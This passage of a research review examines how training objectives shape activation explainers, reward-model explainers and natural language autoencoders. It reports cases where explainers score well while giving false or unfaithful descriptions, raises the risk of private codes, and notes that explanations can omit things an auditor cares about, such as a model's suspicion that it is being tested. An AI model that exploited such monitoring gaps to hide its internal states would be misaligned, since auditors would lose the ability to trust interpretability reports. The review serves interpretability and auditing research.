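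For example, after supervised training, the explainer described one Llama feature as "references to naval ships and their specifications", and none of the ten test sentences activated the feature. After one round of DPO, the description mentioned shipbuilding and the fates of ship classes, and eight sentences activated the feature. After a second round, it mentioned the commissioning and cancellation of Royal Navy ships, and all ten did.

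Not every description improved in the first round. For a feature that responds to superscript tags in web pages, that round replaced a vague description of HTML tags with a specific but wrong one about table footnotes. Generative accuracy stayed at zero until the second round, when the description identified the right tag.

Two other examples compare the tuned explainer with Neuronpedia. Neuronpedia's default label for one Gemma feature was "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions". A sentence about HTML written from this label did not activate the feature. The tuned explainer's description named the Dart programming language, one of Dart's core libraries, a particular file and several programming terms. A sentence written from this description produced an activation of 135.5, above Neuronpedia's recorded maximum of 80.6 for the feature.

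GPT-5 had described one Llama feature as "third-person singular present-tense verbs ending in '-s,'" but a sentence with the verbs "checks", "signs" and "sends" produced no activation. The tuned explainer described the feature as film titles containing the word "Hates", and a sentence listing three such invented titles produced an activation of 12.4, about four times the recorded maximum.

*SAEExplainer* treats GPT-5's description as a hallucination, but "hates" is a third-person singular verb ending in "-s", so the description may just be far too broad. The tuned description could also be partly wrong. The test sentence contained both film titles and the word "Hates", so we can't tell from the score whether the feature needs the titles. Similarly, the Dart sentence repeated nearly every term in its description, and any one of them might have activated the feature.

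### How much of the gain is faithfulness?

The main measure closely resembles the training score. In both, a language model reads an explanation and writes sentences of 15 to 30 words, and the researchers check whether the feature fires. The prompts differ, which makes it harder for the explainer to exploit one wording. But an explainer that had learned only to suggest good trigger sentences would score well on both.

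The tuned explainer's gains shrink as the measures become less like the training score. Across all six layers, it beat Neuronpedia's default labels by an average of 21 points on generative accuracy, 16 on the input score and 8 on the output score. The output score concerns the feature's effect on what the model writes, and is the only one of the three that doesn't depend on sentences written from the explanation.

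The output gain is probably real, however, because the tuned explainer beat the default labels on the output score in every layer tested. Training on what makes a feature fire therefore seems to have slightly improved the explainer's descriptions of what the feature does. On the Llama layer in the table, though, the 95% confidence interval for the gain over the default labels runs from 0.7 to 12.7 points, which is wide enough that a 5-point gain from one round of DPO could be chance.

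Stronger selection can reverse this benefit. In an experiment on Gemma-2 9B, the researchers built preference pairs from two, six or ten candidates per feature. As the number of candidates increased, generative accuracy rose and the output score fell. They conclude that optimising strictly for maximum activation "inherently imposes a penalty on broad semantic fidelity". The first improvements probably come from replacing vague descriptions with specific ones, which helps on every measure, while stronger selection favours whichever detail activates the feature most.

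Taking the maximum probably makes this worse. In an invented example, a feature fires at strength 6 on "hates" in ordinary sentences and at strength 10 on "Hates" in film titles. The description "the word 'hates'" covers everything the feature responds to, but it scores only 6 if none of its four texts includes a film title. "Film titles containing 'Hates'" scores 10, so the more complete description may become the rejected example. A description can also score well by luck. If each of its four texts has a one in four chance of activating the feature, at least one will do so about 68% of the time.

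None of the three automated measures would catch an explanation that describes too narrow a range of inputs, as with the "stop" feature. A small human test in *SAEExplainer* does use passages that activate the feature. Three people read an explanation and two similar texts, one that strongly activated the feature and one that didn't activate it, and chose the text that fitted the explanation. Out of 50 features, they were right on average for 43.7 using the tuned explanations, 40.7 using Claude's labels and 31.0 using Neuronpedia's default labels, compared with 25 expected from guessing.

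The tuned explanations beat the default labels by almost 13 features, which is good evidence that they are more accurate, although their lead of three over Claude's could be chance. However, the test used only strong activations, which even a narrow description is likely to cover.

This test also comes closest to measuring readability. Nobody rated how easy the explanations were to follow, but people couldn't have used them to choose the right text if they were incomprehensible. Tuning may still have made them harder to read. The tuned description of the Dart feature has 30 words and a file path, while the label it improves on has 11 words and no code. If that example is typical, tuning on activations makes explanations more accurate but somewhat less readable, which is the opposite of the worry about text-only judges.

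The explanations also became more distinct from one another. Among pairs of Llama features with very different directions, both features got nearly the same description in 15.9% of pairs with Neuronpedia's default labels and 3.7% with the tuned explainer. A text-only reward should make explanations less distinct.

### Explaining a reward model's choices

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) takes the approach Jingyi He's team used on SAE features and applies it to reward models. It trains language models to explain why a reward model scored one reply higher than another. These explainers see the question and both replies but no activations, so the study is evidence about preference tuning, not about reading internal states.

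Each explanation names one behaviour that is more evident in the higher-scoring reply, such as answering directly before giving context. To test it, another model makes a small edit to each reply. Adding the behaviour to the lower-scoring reply should raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scoring reply should lower its score. The preferred set for DPO contains the explanations that pass both tests, and the rejected set contains an equal number that don't. Keeping the sets equal in size prevents the explainer from being rewarded just for listing more behaviours.

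The table shows results with Qwen3-4B, a small open model, as the explainer and three different reward models as targets. For preference prediction, a judge model reads one explanation and both replies, then picks the reply that would score higher if only the named behaviour counted.

| Target reward model | Passed both tests, before DPO | After DPO | Preference prediction, before DPO | After DPO |
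|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 32.33% | 48.44% | 73.56% | 91.56% |
| Skywork | 27.14% | 41.43% | 60.78% | 86.19% |
| RM-Mistral | 37.96% | 42.86% | 78.47% | 86.84% |

Both measures also rose on all three targets for the two other explainers that He and colleagues trained. GPT-4o, which had written the examples for supervised training, passed both tests 35.57% of the time on FsfairX and scored 74.56% on preference prediction. The small explainer was therefore about as good as GPT-4o before DPO and clearly better afterwards.

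An explanation can predict the preferred reply without being faithful. The explainer has access to which reply scored higher, so it can name any visible difference between the two, whether or not that difference affected the score. On FsfairX, more than nine in ten explanations led the judge to the right reply after tuning, but fewer than half passed both editing tests. A reader who compared the explanations with the two replies would have found most of them convincing.

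The editing test is more demanding, but it has weaknesses too. It was both the training signal and the main measure of success, as with SAE features, although a different model made the edits for the final evaluation. Any change in the right direction counts, however small, so some wrong explanations will pass by luck.

An edit can also change more than the behaviour it targets. In one example, a user asks why cattle can fly. The lower-scoring reply rambles and at one point suggests that cattle have wings. To make it more direct, the editing model put "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start, and the score rose from 0.30 to 3.03. This also made the reply more clearly correct, so the test can't show how much of the increase came from directness.

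He and colleagues describe their explanations as more readable, but they did not measure readability. A language model graded whether each set of explanations picked out real differences between the replies, at the right level of detail and in the right direction. It was instructed to ignore fluency, polish and length. The grades rose after DPO, which is further evidence that the explanations became more accurate, but not that people found them clearer.

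Repairing the reward models gives better evidence that the explanations are useful. He and colleagues used the tuned explainer on cases where RM-Mistral disagreed with human preferences, and kept only the explanations that passed both editing tests. The biases they found included a preference for padding, a polished and prestigious style, overly assertive wording, and precise statements of uncertainty that made a reply seem more credible. A reward model with these biases would be a poor judge of activation explanations based on their text alone.

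They then added such features to worse replies and trained the reward model to keep preferring the better ones. The model's average score on a test of resistance to superficial cues rose from 70.2% to 78.7%, compared with 76.2% after training on the same amount of ordinary preference data. The same procedure beat ordinary data by 3 points for FsfairX but only 0.4 points for Skywork. These gains suggest the explanations identified real biases, but the experiment didn't compare the explainer before and after DPO, so it can't show how much preference tuning helped.

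### Why private codes are less likely here

In both experiments, an ordinary language model has to read the explanation before anyone can test it. The model either writes sentences from a feature description or edits a reply to add the behaviour that the explanation names. *Self-CTRL* (2026) proposes a similar reward for models that explain their own answers, based on how well an outside simulator (a person or a program) can predict the model's behaviour from the explanation. Its example is a model that refuses prompts if and only if they contain the word "bomb". This would be a bad rule, but stating it truthfully and simply would help an auditor predict when the model will refuse.

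Using an outside reader puts some pressure on the explainer to write comprehensibly, even without a reward for readability. The reader stays fixed during training, so it can't develop a private code with the explainer, as the second half of a natural language autoencoder can. But the reader is a language model, which can easily process long lists of file names and technical terms, so keeping it fixed does more to keep explanations meaningful than to make them easy to read.

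### Where an explainer learns to use the activation

A higher score after training doesn't always mean that an explainer reads activations better. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) ran standard interpretability procedures on a target model, then used supervised learning, without any preferences, to teach explainers to predict the results.

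For SAE features, the training answers were again Neuronpedia labels. A Llama 3.1 8B explainer reached an average simulation score of 0.451 on unseen features of its own base model, compared with 0.433 for the labels. An explainer trained with supervision can slightly outperform the labels it learned from, probably because mistakes in individual labels partly cancel out. The gain is much smaller than the one *SAEExplainer* reports for DPO, but the two studies use different scores and can't be compared directly.

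The researchers also examined 100 explanations that a judge model had scored zero for not matching the Neuronpedia label. Only 27% were real failures by the explainer. Most of the other zero scores came from bad labels, inconsistent judging or features that rarely fire. A reward for resembling a reference description would have penalised many of these explanations even though they were right.

In a second task, the explainer had to predict whether replacing some of the target model's activations would change its next word, and to what. The researchers gave the target model a prompt such as "Paris is the capital of", then swapped in activations from "Rome is the capital of". When Qwen3-8B was both explainer and target, it got both predictions right 64.0% of the time after training, compared with 5.0% before.

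Most of this improvement didn't require the activation. An explainer trained without it, but given the sentence, layer and token position, still scored 59.9%. For Llama, the scores were 48.6% with the activation and 45.2% without. The explainers had mainly learned how the task works and what usually happens, and the activation added three or four points. Even a behavioural training signal, in this case answers from real interventions on the target model, doesn't ensure that an explainer relies on the activation.

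*Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) separates these two kinds of learning more clearly. A small network, the adapter, converts an activation from one model into input vectors for another language model, the decoder, which writes the answer. The adapter first learns to help a frozen decoder reconstruct the source text. The adapter and decoder then both train on about 950,000 questions and answers about such texts.

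The researchers tested the tuned decoder and the adapter separately. With no activation to work from, the tuned decoder did much better than an untuned one on classification-style questions, such as those about sentiment or topic, but remained weak at recovering specific facts and summarising the text. The adapter with an untuned decoder gave only a modest improvement. The full system was best at facts and summaries, so the adapter supplied information about the particular activation, while tuning mainly taught the decoder how to answer.

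The tuned decoder also worked with a different target model when the researchers retrained only the adapter. For one pair of models, the overall scores were slightly higher than when they trained both the decoder and the adapter on the new target. Much of what the decoder had learned therefore wasn't specific to the original target model.

Even the full system often produced fluent answers with wrong details. On fact questions, two judge models with access to the source text rated 64% to 70% of its answers at least partly right about the topic, but only 24% to 30% at least partly right about the details. For example, when a source reported that Syria had withdrawn security forces from parts of Lebanon, the system wrote that Lebanese forces were entering a refugee camp to stop an influx of Palestinians.

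Neither of these studies used preference tuning, but they suggest how it could mislead a developer. If preference tuning mostly changes how the explainer answers, scores on a question-answering test could rise without the explainer extracting any more information from the activation. The developer could detect this by repeating the test with the activation removed or replaced by one from an unrelated text.

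An explainer would find it harder to pass tests on SAE features while ignoring its input vector. The dictionaries in *SAEExplainer* contain between 16,384 and 131,072 features, so it would almost never describe the right one. The gains from DPO must therefore depend on the vector. But the explainer may not be extracting more information from it, because it had already generated every winning explanation itself. DPO may have mainly made it more consistent at giving specific details that it could previously produce only some of the time.

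Preference tuning made explanations more faithful by several measures when the winning explanations were chosen by testing the target model. Bauer and colleagues used the same optimizer on activation oracles with a language model as judge, and their training often collapsed. The judge may not be the only reason for the difference, since describing a single feature in one sentence is easier than answering open questions about activations. Neither *SAEExplainer* nor He and colleagues trained a second explainer on the same candidates using winners chosen by a text-only judge, so their results can't show how much faithfulness would have been lost with such a judge.

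## Training runs that reward reconstruction instead of readability

In a natural language autoencoder (NLA), one model, the verbalizer, describes an activation, and a second model, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The verbalizer earns more reward when the rebuilt activation is closer to the original, and nobody's opinion of the text affects that reward.

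Training on reconstruction is roughly the reverse of tuning on readers' ratings, because it rewards explanations for carrying information about the activation, whether or not anyone can read them. If readability and faithfulness conflict, NLA explanations should become more faithful and harder to read as training goes on.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found that explanations for three Claude models became more informative but worse written during training. Some of the decline in writing quality seems to have been avoidable. Later experiments show that an explanation can reconstruct an activation well even when most of its claims are false.

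### How a natural language autoencoder learns

The verbalizer starts as a copy of the target model. It is prompted to describe a vector, and the prompt contains one special token. The experimenter replaces that token's input vector with the activation, rescaled by a constant, and the verbalizer writes an explanation of four or five short passages. The reconstructor is another copy of the target model, cut off after the layer that the activation came from. It takes the explanation as input, and a learned affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector) turns the reconstructor's activation at the last token into an estimate of the original activation.

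Training reduces the average squared distance between the activation $h$ and the guess:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z) \rVert^2\big]$$

Here $z$ is the explanation and $\mathrm{AR}(z)$ is what the reconstructor makes of it. The size of this error depends on how much activations vary in the first place, so researchers usually report the fraction of variance explained:

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

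where $\bar{h}$ is the mean activation. Suppose that always guessing the mean gives an average squared error of 0.5, and guessing from explanations gives 0.15. The FVE is then $1 - 0.15/0.5 = 0.7$.

Plain copies of the target model can't learn this task reliably. The verbalizer has never received a middle-layer activation in place of a word, so it writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore gave both models a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and listed the features a language model would use to predict what came next. The verbalizer learned to write Claude's list from the activation at the end of the snippet, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the list. The warm start typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

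Claude had no access to the activations, so the warm start trains the verbalizer to imitate Claude's informed guesses about them. The researchers acknowledge that their prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and that the lists introduce unknown biases.

The next stage is reinforcement learning. In the version for open models, the verbalizer writes several explanations of each activation, and training makes those with smaller reconstruction errors more likely. The reconstructor trains at the same time by ordinary regression on the same explanations. A KL penalty limits how far the verbalizer drifts from its warm start. The Claude NLAs ended with an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. FVE grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each equal gain took several times as much training as the last.

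In some early runs without the warm start, the text degenerated into garble while FVE went on rising.

### More informative but worse written

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the explanations in five settings where they could predict something the activation should encode. Scores rose during training on all three models, though some gains were small. For the Opus 4.6 NLA, accuracy on a classification test went from 83% to 86%. The researchers note that a language model given the full input text would probably do well on all five tests. The gains show that the explanations came to carry more information, but all of it may have been available in the text.

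Editing the explanations gives evidence about the target model's behaviour. In one case, Opus 4.6 was about to complete a couplet with "rabbit", and the NLA's explanation mentioned rabbits. The researchers changed the explanation to mention a mouse, rebuilt an activation from each version, and added the difference to the target model's activation. Opus 4.6 then stopped using "rabbit" and usually rhymed with "mouse" or "house". Only about half of the attempts succeeded, though, and some of the lines were odd.

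In another case, the system prompt offered a reward for even numbers, but the user asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation made the model give odd numbers more often. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* suggests a weaker reading, that the added vector works like a new instruction about even numbers. The experiment shows that the activation affects the choice of number, but it can't show that the explanation correctly describes the activation as a belief about rewards.

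Writing quality fell steadily over training, while the rate of false claims about the input was substantial and stayed roughly flat. Claims about themes were more accurate than claims about specifics. For the Opus 4.6 NLA, the input supported 64% of thematic claims, 28% of claims that named an entity and 24% of claims about details. For example, an explanation of a passage on Korean royal records cited a chronicle that the passage never mentioned.

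The writing may have gotten worse because readability trades off against faithfulness, or only because nothing in training rewarded good prose. Improving the writing and checking whether FVE falls could distinguish the two, since better prose would have to make reconstruction worse only if there is a trade-off.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for hidden codes by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their bullet points or translating them into French before giving them to the reconstructor. FVE dropped only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training. The information was therefore mostly in the text's meaning rather than its exact wording, which suggests that another model could reword the explanations more clearly with little loss.

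Two other rewrites lowered FVE substantially. One removed contradictory claims to make each explanation coherent, and the other cut each explanation to two or three sentences. Both remove content, so a lower FVE was to be expected. But the first result also suggests that contradictions, which make an NLA explanation harder to read, help the reconstructor. Three conflicting guesses at a person's name, as in the Jonn Hart example, may together narrow down the activation better than any one of them. Readability does seem to conflict with reconstruction here, although "a man's name, probably English" might convey much the same thing as the three guesses.

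The best evidence against a strict trade-off comes from a detail of the reward. According to *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a summary of the method, the verbalizer's reward is the negative logarithm of the squared error:

$$r = -\log \lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z) \rVert^2$$

The logarithm was meant to keep a few enormous errors from dominating the training of an NLA for Gemma-3-27B, a Google model with some unusually large activations. It no longer served this purpose once the researchers began scaling all activations to the same length, so they dropped it in informal experiments. Without it, training was slower and scores on chain-of-thought tests were slightly lower, but writing quality and coherence were substantially higher at the same FVE.

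With the logarithm, halving the error always raises the reward by the same amount. Going from 0.4 to 0.2 adds 0.69, and so does going from 0.2 to 0.1, whereas under the plain error the first improvement counts twice as much as the second. The logarithm therefore puts relatively more weight on activations that the NLA already reconstructs well, and training may have made the verbalizer's prose less clear in exchange for small further reductions in error. Nobody has tested this explanation. It also fits poorly with versions of reinforcement learning that rescale rewards within each group of explanations, since rescaling cancels most of the difference between the logarithmic and plain rewards when the errors in a group are similar.

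Whatever the cause, two NLAs with equal FVE differed substantially in how well they wrote, so at least part of the decline under the original reward was unnecessary. The evidence is limited because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give no figures for these runs. The slightly lower test scores could also mean that the better writing made the explanations slightly worse in a way that FVE doesn't measure.

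### Good reconstruction from false claims

Calling NLA explanations "more faithful" because their FVE rose assumes that FVE measures faithfulness. An experiment posted on a forum in 2026 tested this assumption by corrupting the warm start. The experimenters trained NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B using code released by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. For one NLA's warm start, they told Claude to work out what a model would be thinking about and then write related but entirely false nonsense. Given an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century. A control NLA had the usual warm start. Afterwards, Claude Opus 4.8 divided explanations of 1,000 new texts into claims and scored each claim against its text, allowing partial credit.

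| | Usual warm start | False warm start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Claims supported by the input, after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Claims supported by the input, after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

Reinforcement learning almost closed the gap in FVE between the two NLAs, but the share of their claims that the input supported still differed about elevenfold. In the control, that share fell by almost two thirds while FVE rose, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the false-claim rate of their Claude NLAs stayed flat. The control used a much smaller target model and a fifth as many documents as the released configuration, and either difference might explain why the results differ.

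A claim that the input doesn't support could still be true of the activation, as with a secret word. But that possibility can't justify this NLA's unsupported claims, because the NLA learned to write claims that Claude had chosen for being false.

The false explanations reconstructed well partly because they weren't entirely false. Like the trained NLA, Claude nearly always quoted the last words of the snippet correctly, even when it was told to make everything up. The last passage of an NLA explanation usually describes the final token. Earlier work had found that removing this passage ruins the reconstruction, while removing the others makes little difference. The experimenters also trained an NLA whose warm start contained only that last passage, and it reached an FVE of 0.67. A person using an NLA can already read the final token in the input, so a large part of FVE may reflect information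 that the reader doesn't need.

The false claims may also have been informative. Claude's nonsense was related to each text, so a reconstructor trained on enough of it could learn which kinds of nonsense go with which activations.

The same experimenters tried two warm starts with irrelevant wording. In one, every explanation ended with a call for the destruction of Carthage, and in the other, Claude worked a love of Carthage into its descriptions. Reinforcement learning eliminated the closing sentence within 100 iterations. The share of the second NLA's explanations that mentioned Carthage fell to 9% after 100 iterations and 0.6% after 200. Explanations were limited to 150 tokens, so words that didn't help the reconstructor took up space that useful words could have filled. The reconstruction reward evidently removes useless text quickly, but it leaves false text in place if that text helps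 identify the activation.

### Which claims the reconstruction depends on

An NLA could still be useful if readers could tell which of its claims mattered to the reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time and measured how much the reconstruction error grew. On average, deleting a true claim increased the error more than deleting a false one. Deleting a false claim that was related to the text increased it more than deleting an unrelated one, presumably because the name of the wrong Korean king still indicates that the text is about Korean history. Both patterns were noisy, and the researchers consider the reconstructor only a weak check on individual claims. True claims were also more likely to recur in the explanations of neighbouring tokens, so repetition was another useful sign that a claim was true.

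In a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, Dingeto replaced 1,517 specific claims with false alternatives, one at a time, instead of deleting them. The reconstruction got noticeably worse for only 1.6% to 4.2% of the replacements, depending on the threshold. These figures are lower bounds because reconstruction isn't very sensitive to small edits. In a control test, reconstruction recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time.

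A test on another NLA, for Qwen 3.6-27B, seems to show the opposite. Replacing all the names, numbers and quotations in an explanation with others of the same kind, such as "Stripe Payment" for "Bing Maps", lowered FVE by 0.219 on average. Rewriting the topic and style while keeping the specifics lowered it by only 0.072. About 90% of the specific claims had no support in the input, so the reconstruction apparently depended heavily on false details. A released NLA showed the same pattern with larger drops, of 0.394 and 0.103.

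The two tests are compatible. Changing one detail leaves the others in place, and those may be enough to identify the activation. Changing every detail removes them all, probably including the quotation of the final words, which matters more than anything else in the explanation. Either way, a reader can't infer from a high FVE that any particular name or number is right.

### Identifying an activation without describing it

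NLA explanations are good at identifying the activation they came from. Results from a closely related method, cycle-consistent activation oracles, show this clearly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that Slava Chalnev developed this method independently. Its verbalizer was an activation oracle for Qwen3-8B, warmed up on LatentQA questions and text prediction. It then wrote four descriptions of each activation, and reinforcement learning favoured those from which a second model rebuilt a vector pointing in nearly the same direction as the original.

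After 4,000 steps, a rebuilt activation was closer to its own original than to 999 others 95.7% of the time. Yet the descriptions got basic facts wrong. For a text about Alice giving apples to Bob, the oracle described Sarah giving away marbles. A judge reading the oracle's descriptions of final-token activations answered a yes/no question about the text's language correctly only 50.7% of the time, which is close to chance, while a simple classifier trained on the activations was right 99.5% of the time. Training on text in several languages raised the judge's accuracy to 78.5%.

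The oracle had similar trouble with arithmetic. On problems such as "4 * 7 =", it never gave the exact answer when the answer had two digits, although a simple classifier could read the first digit from the activation every time. The oracle could earn the reward without reporting that information.

Denamganaï measured the difference between identifying an activation and describing it truthfully. For each of about 95 conversations, a model wrote a true account and fluent false versions that changed one or two claims. A monitor (a model or a scoring rule) ranked the accounts using the NLA's explanation. The gain is 0% if the explanation helped no more than one from an unrelated conversation, and 100% if the ranking was perfect.

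On Qwen2.5-7B, monitors gained 58% to 74% at picking out the right conversation. A language model reading the explanation gained only 12% on Qwen, and about 25% on Gemma-3-12B, at telling the true account from false ones. The same language model gained 92% to 100% when it read the conversation itself. An activation oracle did little better than the NLA, gaining 19%, so the weakness isn't specific to reconstruction training.

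Denamganaï attributes the weakness to the objective, which compares a reconstruction with one activation and does not require the explanation to rule out a false account. "Sarah gives away marbles" is good enough for this objective if few other activations involve a girl giving away small objects. The preference pairs in *SAEExplainer* at least contrast two explanations of the same feature, but they also reward the explanation that scores highest on a single test.

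FVE also weights information by how much of the variance it accounts for, which may have little to do with its importance. Suppose a target model's suspicion that somebody is testing it makes up 1% of the variance in its activations. An explanation that leaves out the suspicion loses only about 0.01 of FVE, even if the suspicion was the one thing an auditor wanted to know about.

### Longer training can make explanations less useful

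In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested whether explanations keep improving as FVE rises. They trained NLAs on Qwen3-8B for 500 iterations and evaluated them on tasks that resemble a safety audit. One task was to infer an author's age group, native language or historical period from explanations of activations at several points in the author's text. Another was to identify the technique the target model had used to answer a maths problem without writing any steps.

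Every score improved sharply in the first 100 iterations. After that, the NLAs kept getting better at revealing secret words and at mentioning concepts that the researchers had injected into the activations. Scores stayed flat on author age and on whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Scores on maths techniques and historical period declined, even though reconstruction was still improving.

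Bazzani and Mossing suggest that as training continues, information that helps the reconstructor replaces information that would help an auditor. The scores may instead be flat because the activations contain little information about age or about what the model would have done without the hint. Denamganaï's results differ on the second point. In a similar test on two other models, a linear classifier could tell from the activation whether a hint had caused the answer, but the NLA explanations never mentioned the hint.

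The early gains were real, however. Qwen3-8B was more accurate at guessing an author's age group, period and native language from the explanations than from the text itself, for almost every one of 32 ways of phrasing the question. The explanations therefore conveyed things that the model had picked up from the text but couldn't report when asked. (Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen3-8B from the text alone, so the clues were there for a capable enough reader.)

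FVE can rise without the explanations becoming more useful to an auditor. Bazzani and Mossing trained an NLA on activations from 12 consecutive tokens instead of one, a setup that rewards quotation. On average, the longest stretch its explanations copied from the text was 11.2 tokens, compared with 2.8 for the ordinary NLA. A reconstructor given only the last 12 tokens of the text, with no explanation, reached an FVE of 0.64, against about 0.8 for this NLA. Copied text is easy to read and perfectly accurate about the input, but an auditor who already has the input learns nothing from it. So far the copying hasn't clearly harmed performance on the other tests.

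### Rewarding shorter explanations

If NLA explanations get worse because nothing rewards good ones, adding a suitable reward should help. The simplest addition is a length penalty. In a forum experiment with Qwen3-8B, the experimenter subtracted a constant $\lambda$ from the reward for each token in the explanation.

With $\lambda = 0.001$, explanations were 28% shorter and FVE was 0.007 higher than without the penalty, which is effectively no change. With $\lambda = 0.002$, they were about 40% shorter and FVE was 0.015 lower. So at least a quarter of the usual text wasn't needed for reconstruction. Some of the reduction came from terser wording, and some may have come from omitting content, but the experiment didn't separate the two.

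A strong penalty ($\lambda = 0.03$) was much less helpful. Explanations usually shrank to a few words repeating the end of the input, and a few were empty. The repetition is another sign of how much the final tokens contribute to FVE.

The drop of 0.015 at $\lambda = 0.002$ is small, but it would be enough to hide the complete loss of the suspicion in the earlier example, which accounted for 1% of the variance. Shorter explanations take less time to read, but terse notes can be harder to follow than full sentences, and nobody measured whether people understood the shorter explanations better. The experimenter also left the reconstructor frozen by mistake during reinforcement learning, although corrected runs at two of the penalties gave similar results.

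Preference tuning can also make explanations longer. Zhao and colleagues used a reward that favoured recovering more of the source text, and the average explanation grew from 29 to 48 words over four rounds. The reward had no term for length, so it did not directly penalise longer explanations.

### Rewarding names and numbers that appear in the input

Another forum experiment, on Qwen 3.6-27B, rewarded accuracy directly. Ordinary NLA training had raised FVE from 0.185 to 0.413. But when ten language models compared explanations from before and after that training, they picked the later ones only 54.5% of the time, which is within the range of chance. The experimenter then added a fact-checking term to the reward, equal to the share of names and numbers in an explanation that also appear in the input.

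| Further training steps | Fact-checking score | FVE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.124 | 0.413 |
| 400 | 0.268 | 0.417 |
| 800 | 0.417 | 0.419 |

The fact-checking score more than tripled and FVE didn't fall. The NLA could convey as much to the reconstructor with more accurate names, so many of the false names in the original explanations were unnecessary. Model judges now preferred the new explanations 83.6% of the time (confidence interval 75.6% to 89.4%). They might have preferred them for their accuracy rather than their prose, so the figure doesn't establish that the new explanations were easier to read.

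Exact string matching is a crude test of truth. An explanation gets full credit for "Jake" even if it says Jake died and the text says he got married. It gets none for "seventeen" if the text has "17". The verbalizer can also raise its score by naming fewer things, because the score is a share and doesn't count omissions. The steady FVE suggests that it didn't simply stop giving specifics, but some of the gain may have come from leaving out doubtful names or quoting more of the input.

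### Adding a judge to the reward

The closest published test of preference tuning on an NLA is a factuality reward that Bazzani and Mossing added to theirs. Claude Opus 4.8 read the text up to the point of the activation, four sampled continuations of it, and a group of explanations. It scored each explanation from 1 to 9 for the accuracy of its claims about the text and about what would come next. The researchers added the following to the reconstruction reward, where $s$ is the score:

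$$0.0213 \times \frac{s - 5}{4}$$

The constant was chosen so that the judge would account for about half of the variation in reward, which gave the judge about as much influence as the reconstructor.

Using a similar reward throughout training made false claims less common, but mainly because the explanations became vaguer and more hedged. One source text announced a Korean language event offering Cornell gift cards as a prize. The ordinary NLA wrongly described student groups at Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. The supervised NLA wrote "Academic event or presentation announcement involving Korean language or cultural participation", which was right but would fit thousands of texts.

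The supervised prose wasn't easier to read, either. For a list of music genres, the same NLA produced the phrase "informal update elements including genre or impression elements". A judge that checks facts can evidently make an explainer more accurate without making it clearer.

Applying the reward only briefly worked much better. Bazzani and Mossing took NLAs that had finished their 500 iterations and trained them for 50 more with the judge. The NLAs' claims about the text became substantially more accurate, while their vagueness rating rose only from 3.2 to 3.6. The rubric for this phase gave almost no credit for true but empty statements. It also gave garbled text low scores, which slightly rewarded readability, but the researchers didn't report how this affected writing quality.

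Dingeto's attempt to reward better-grounded claims was less successful. He selected explanations whose clauses mattered more to the reconstruction, and he also used reinforcement learning with the same measure as the reward. The measure improved in both cases, but an independent check of individual claims found no change. The verbalizer had merged and rearranged its sentences, which changed the units used to calculate the reward.

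Searches in early December 2026 found no NLA trained with a reward for readability alone. Results so far suggest that such a reward could improve the writing at first without lowering FVE, since several changes to the reward have already improved the text with almost no loss of FVE. They can't show how far this improvement would go, or whether the claims would become more accurate. The reconstruction reward would at least still discourage an NLA from writing explanations that ignored the activation, while an explainer tuned only on ratings would have no such reward.

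The evidence from added rewards is also narrow. The length penalty comes from one forum post about one target model with 8 billion parameters, and the fact-checking term comes from one forum post about one target model with 27 billion. Results may differ for the much larger models that developers most want to audit.

A more basic problem is that these accuracy rewards score explanations mainly against the input text. A verbalizer trained this way could learn to omit anything that the activation encodes but the text doesn't mention. Bazzani and Mossing found one sign of this. After the brief phase with the judge, their NLAs mentioned injected concepts less often, the only meaningful decline across their tests. An injected concept is in the activation but usually not in the text, so a judge checking against the text would tend to mark it as an error. The NLAs' ability to reveal secret words,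 which are also missing from the text, did not meaningfully decline, so 50 iterations did limited damage, though a longer phase might do more.

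## Confidence and hedging in tuned models and in activation explainers

An explanation can misrepresent an activation by sounding too confident, as well as by what it claims. If an activation only weakly suggests pirates, "this is about a pirate" overstates the evidence, even if the text is about one. A faithful explainer would hedge such claims, so the reader would know which ones to check.

*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) gives an example of a missing hedge. The researchers asked an activation oracle for the secret word of a target model that had learned to hide the word "blue". The oracle answered correctly on one prompt and wrongly on another, and both times it wrote that it was 100% confident. But when the researchers sampled 20 answers for each prompt, the right answer made up 75% of the samples for its prompt, and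 the wrong answer made up only 10% for its prompt.

*Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024) defines a score for this kind of mismatch. Each claim $i$ in a response has a decisiveness $d_i$, which is how firmly the wording asserts it, and a confidence $c_i$, which is how sure the model is of it. Both run from 0 to 1. For a response with $n$ claims,

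$$\text{score} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lvert d_i - c_i \rvert$$

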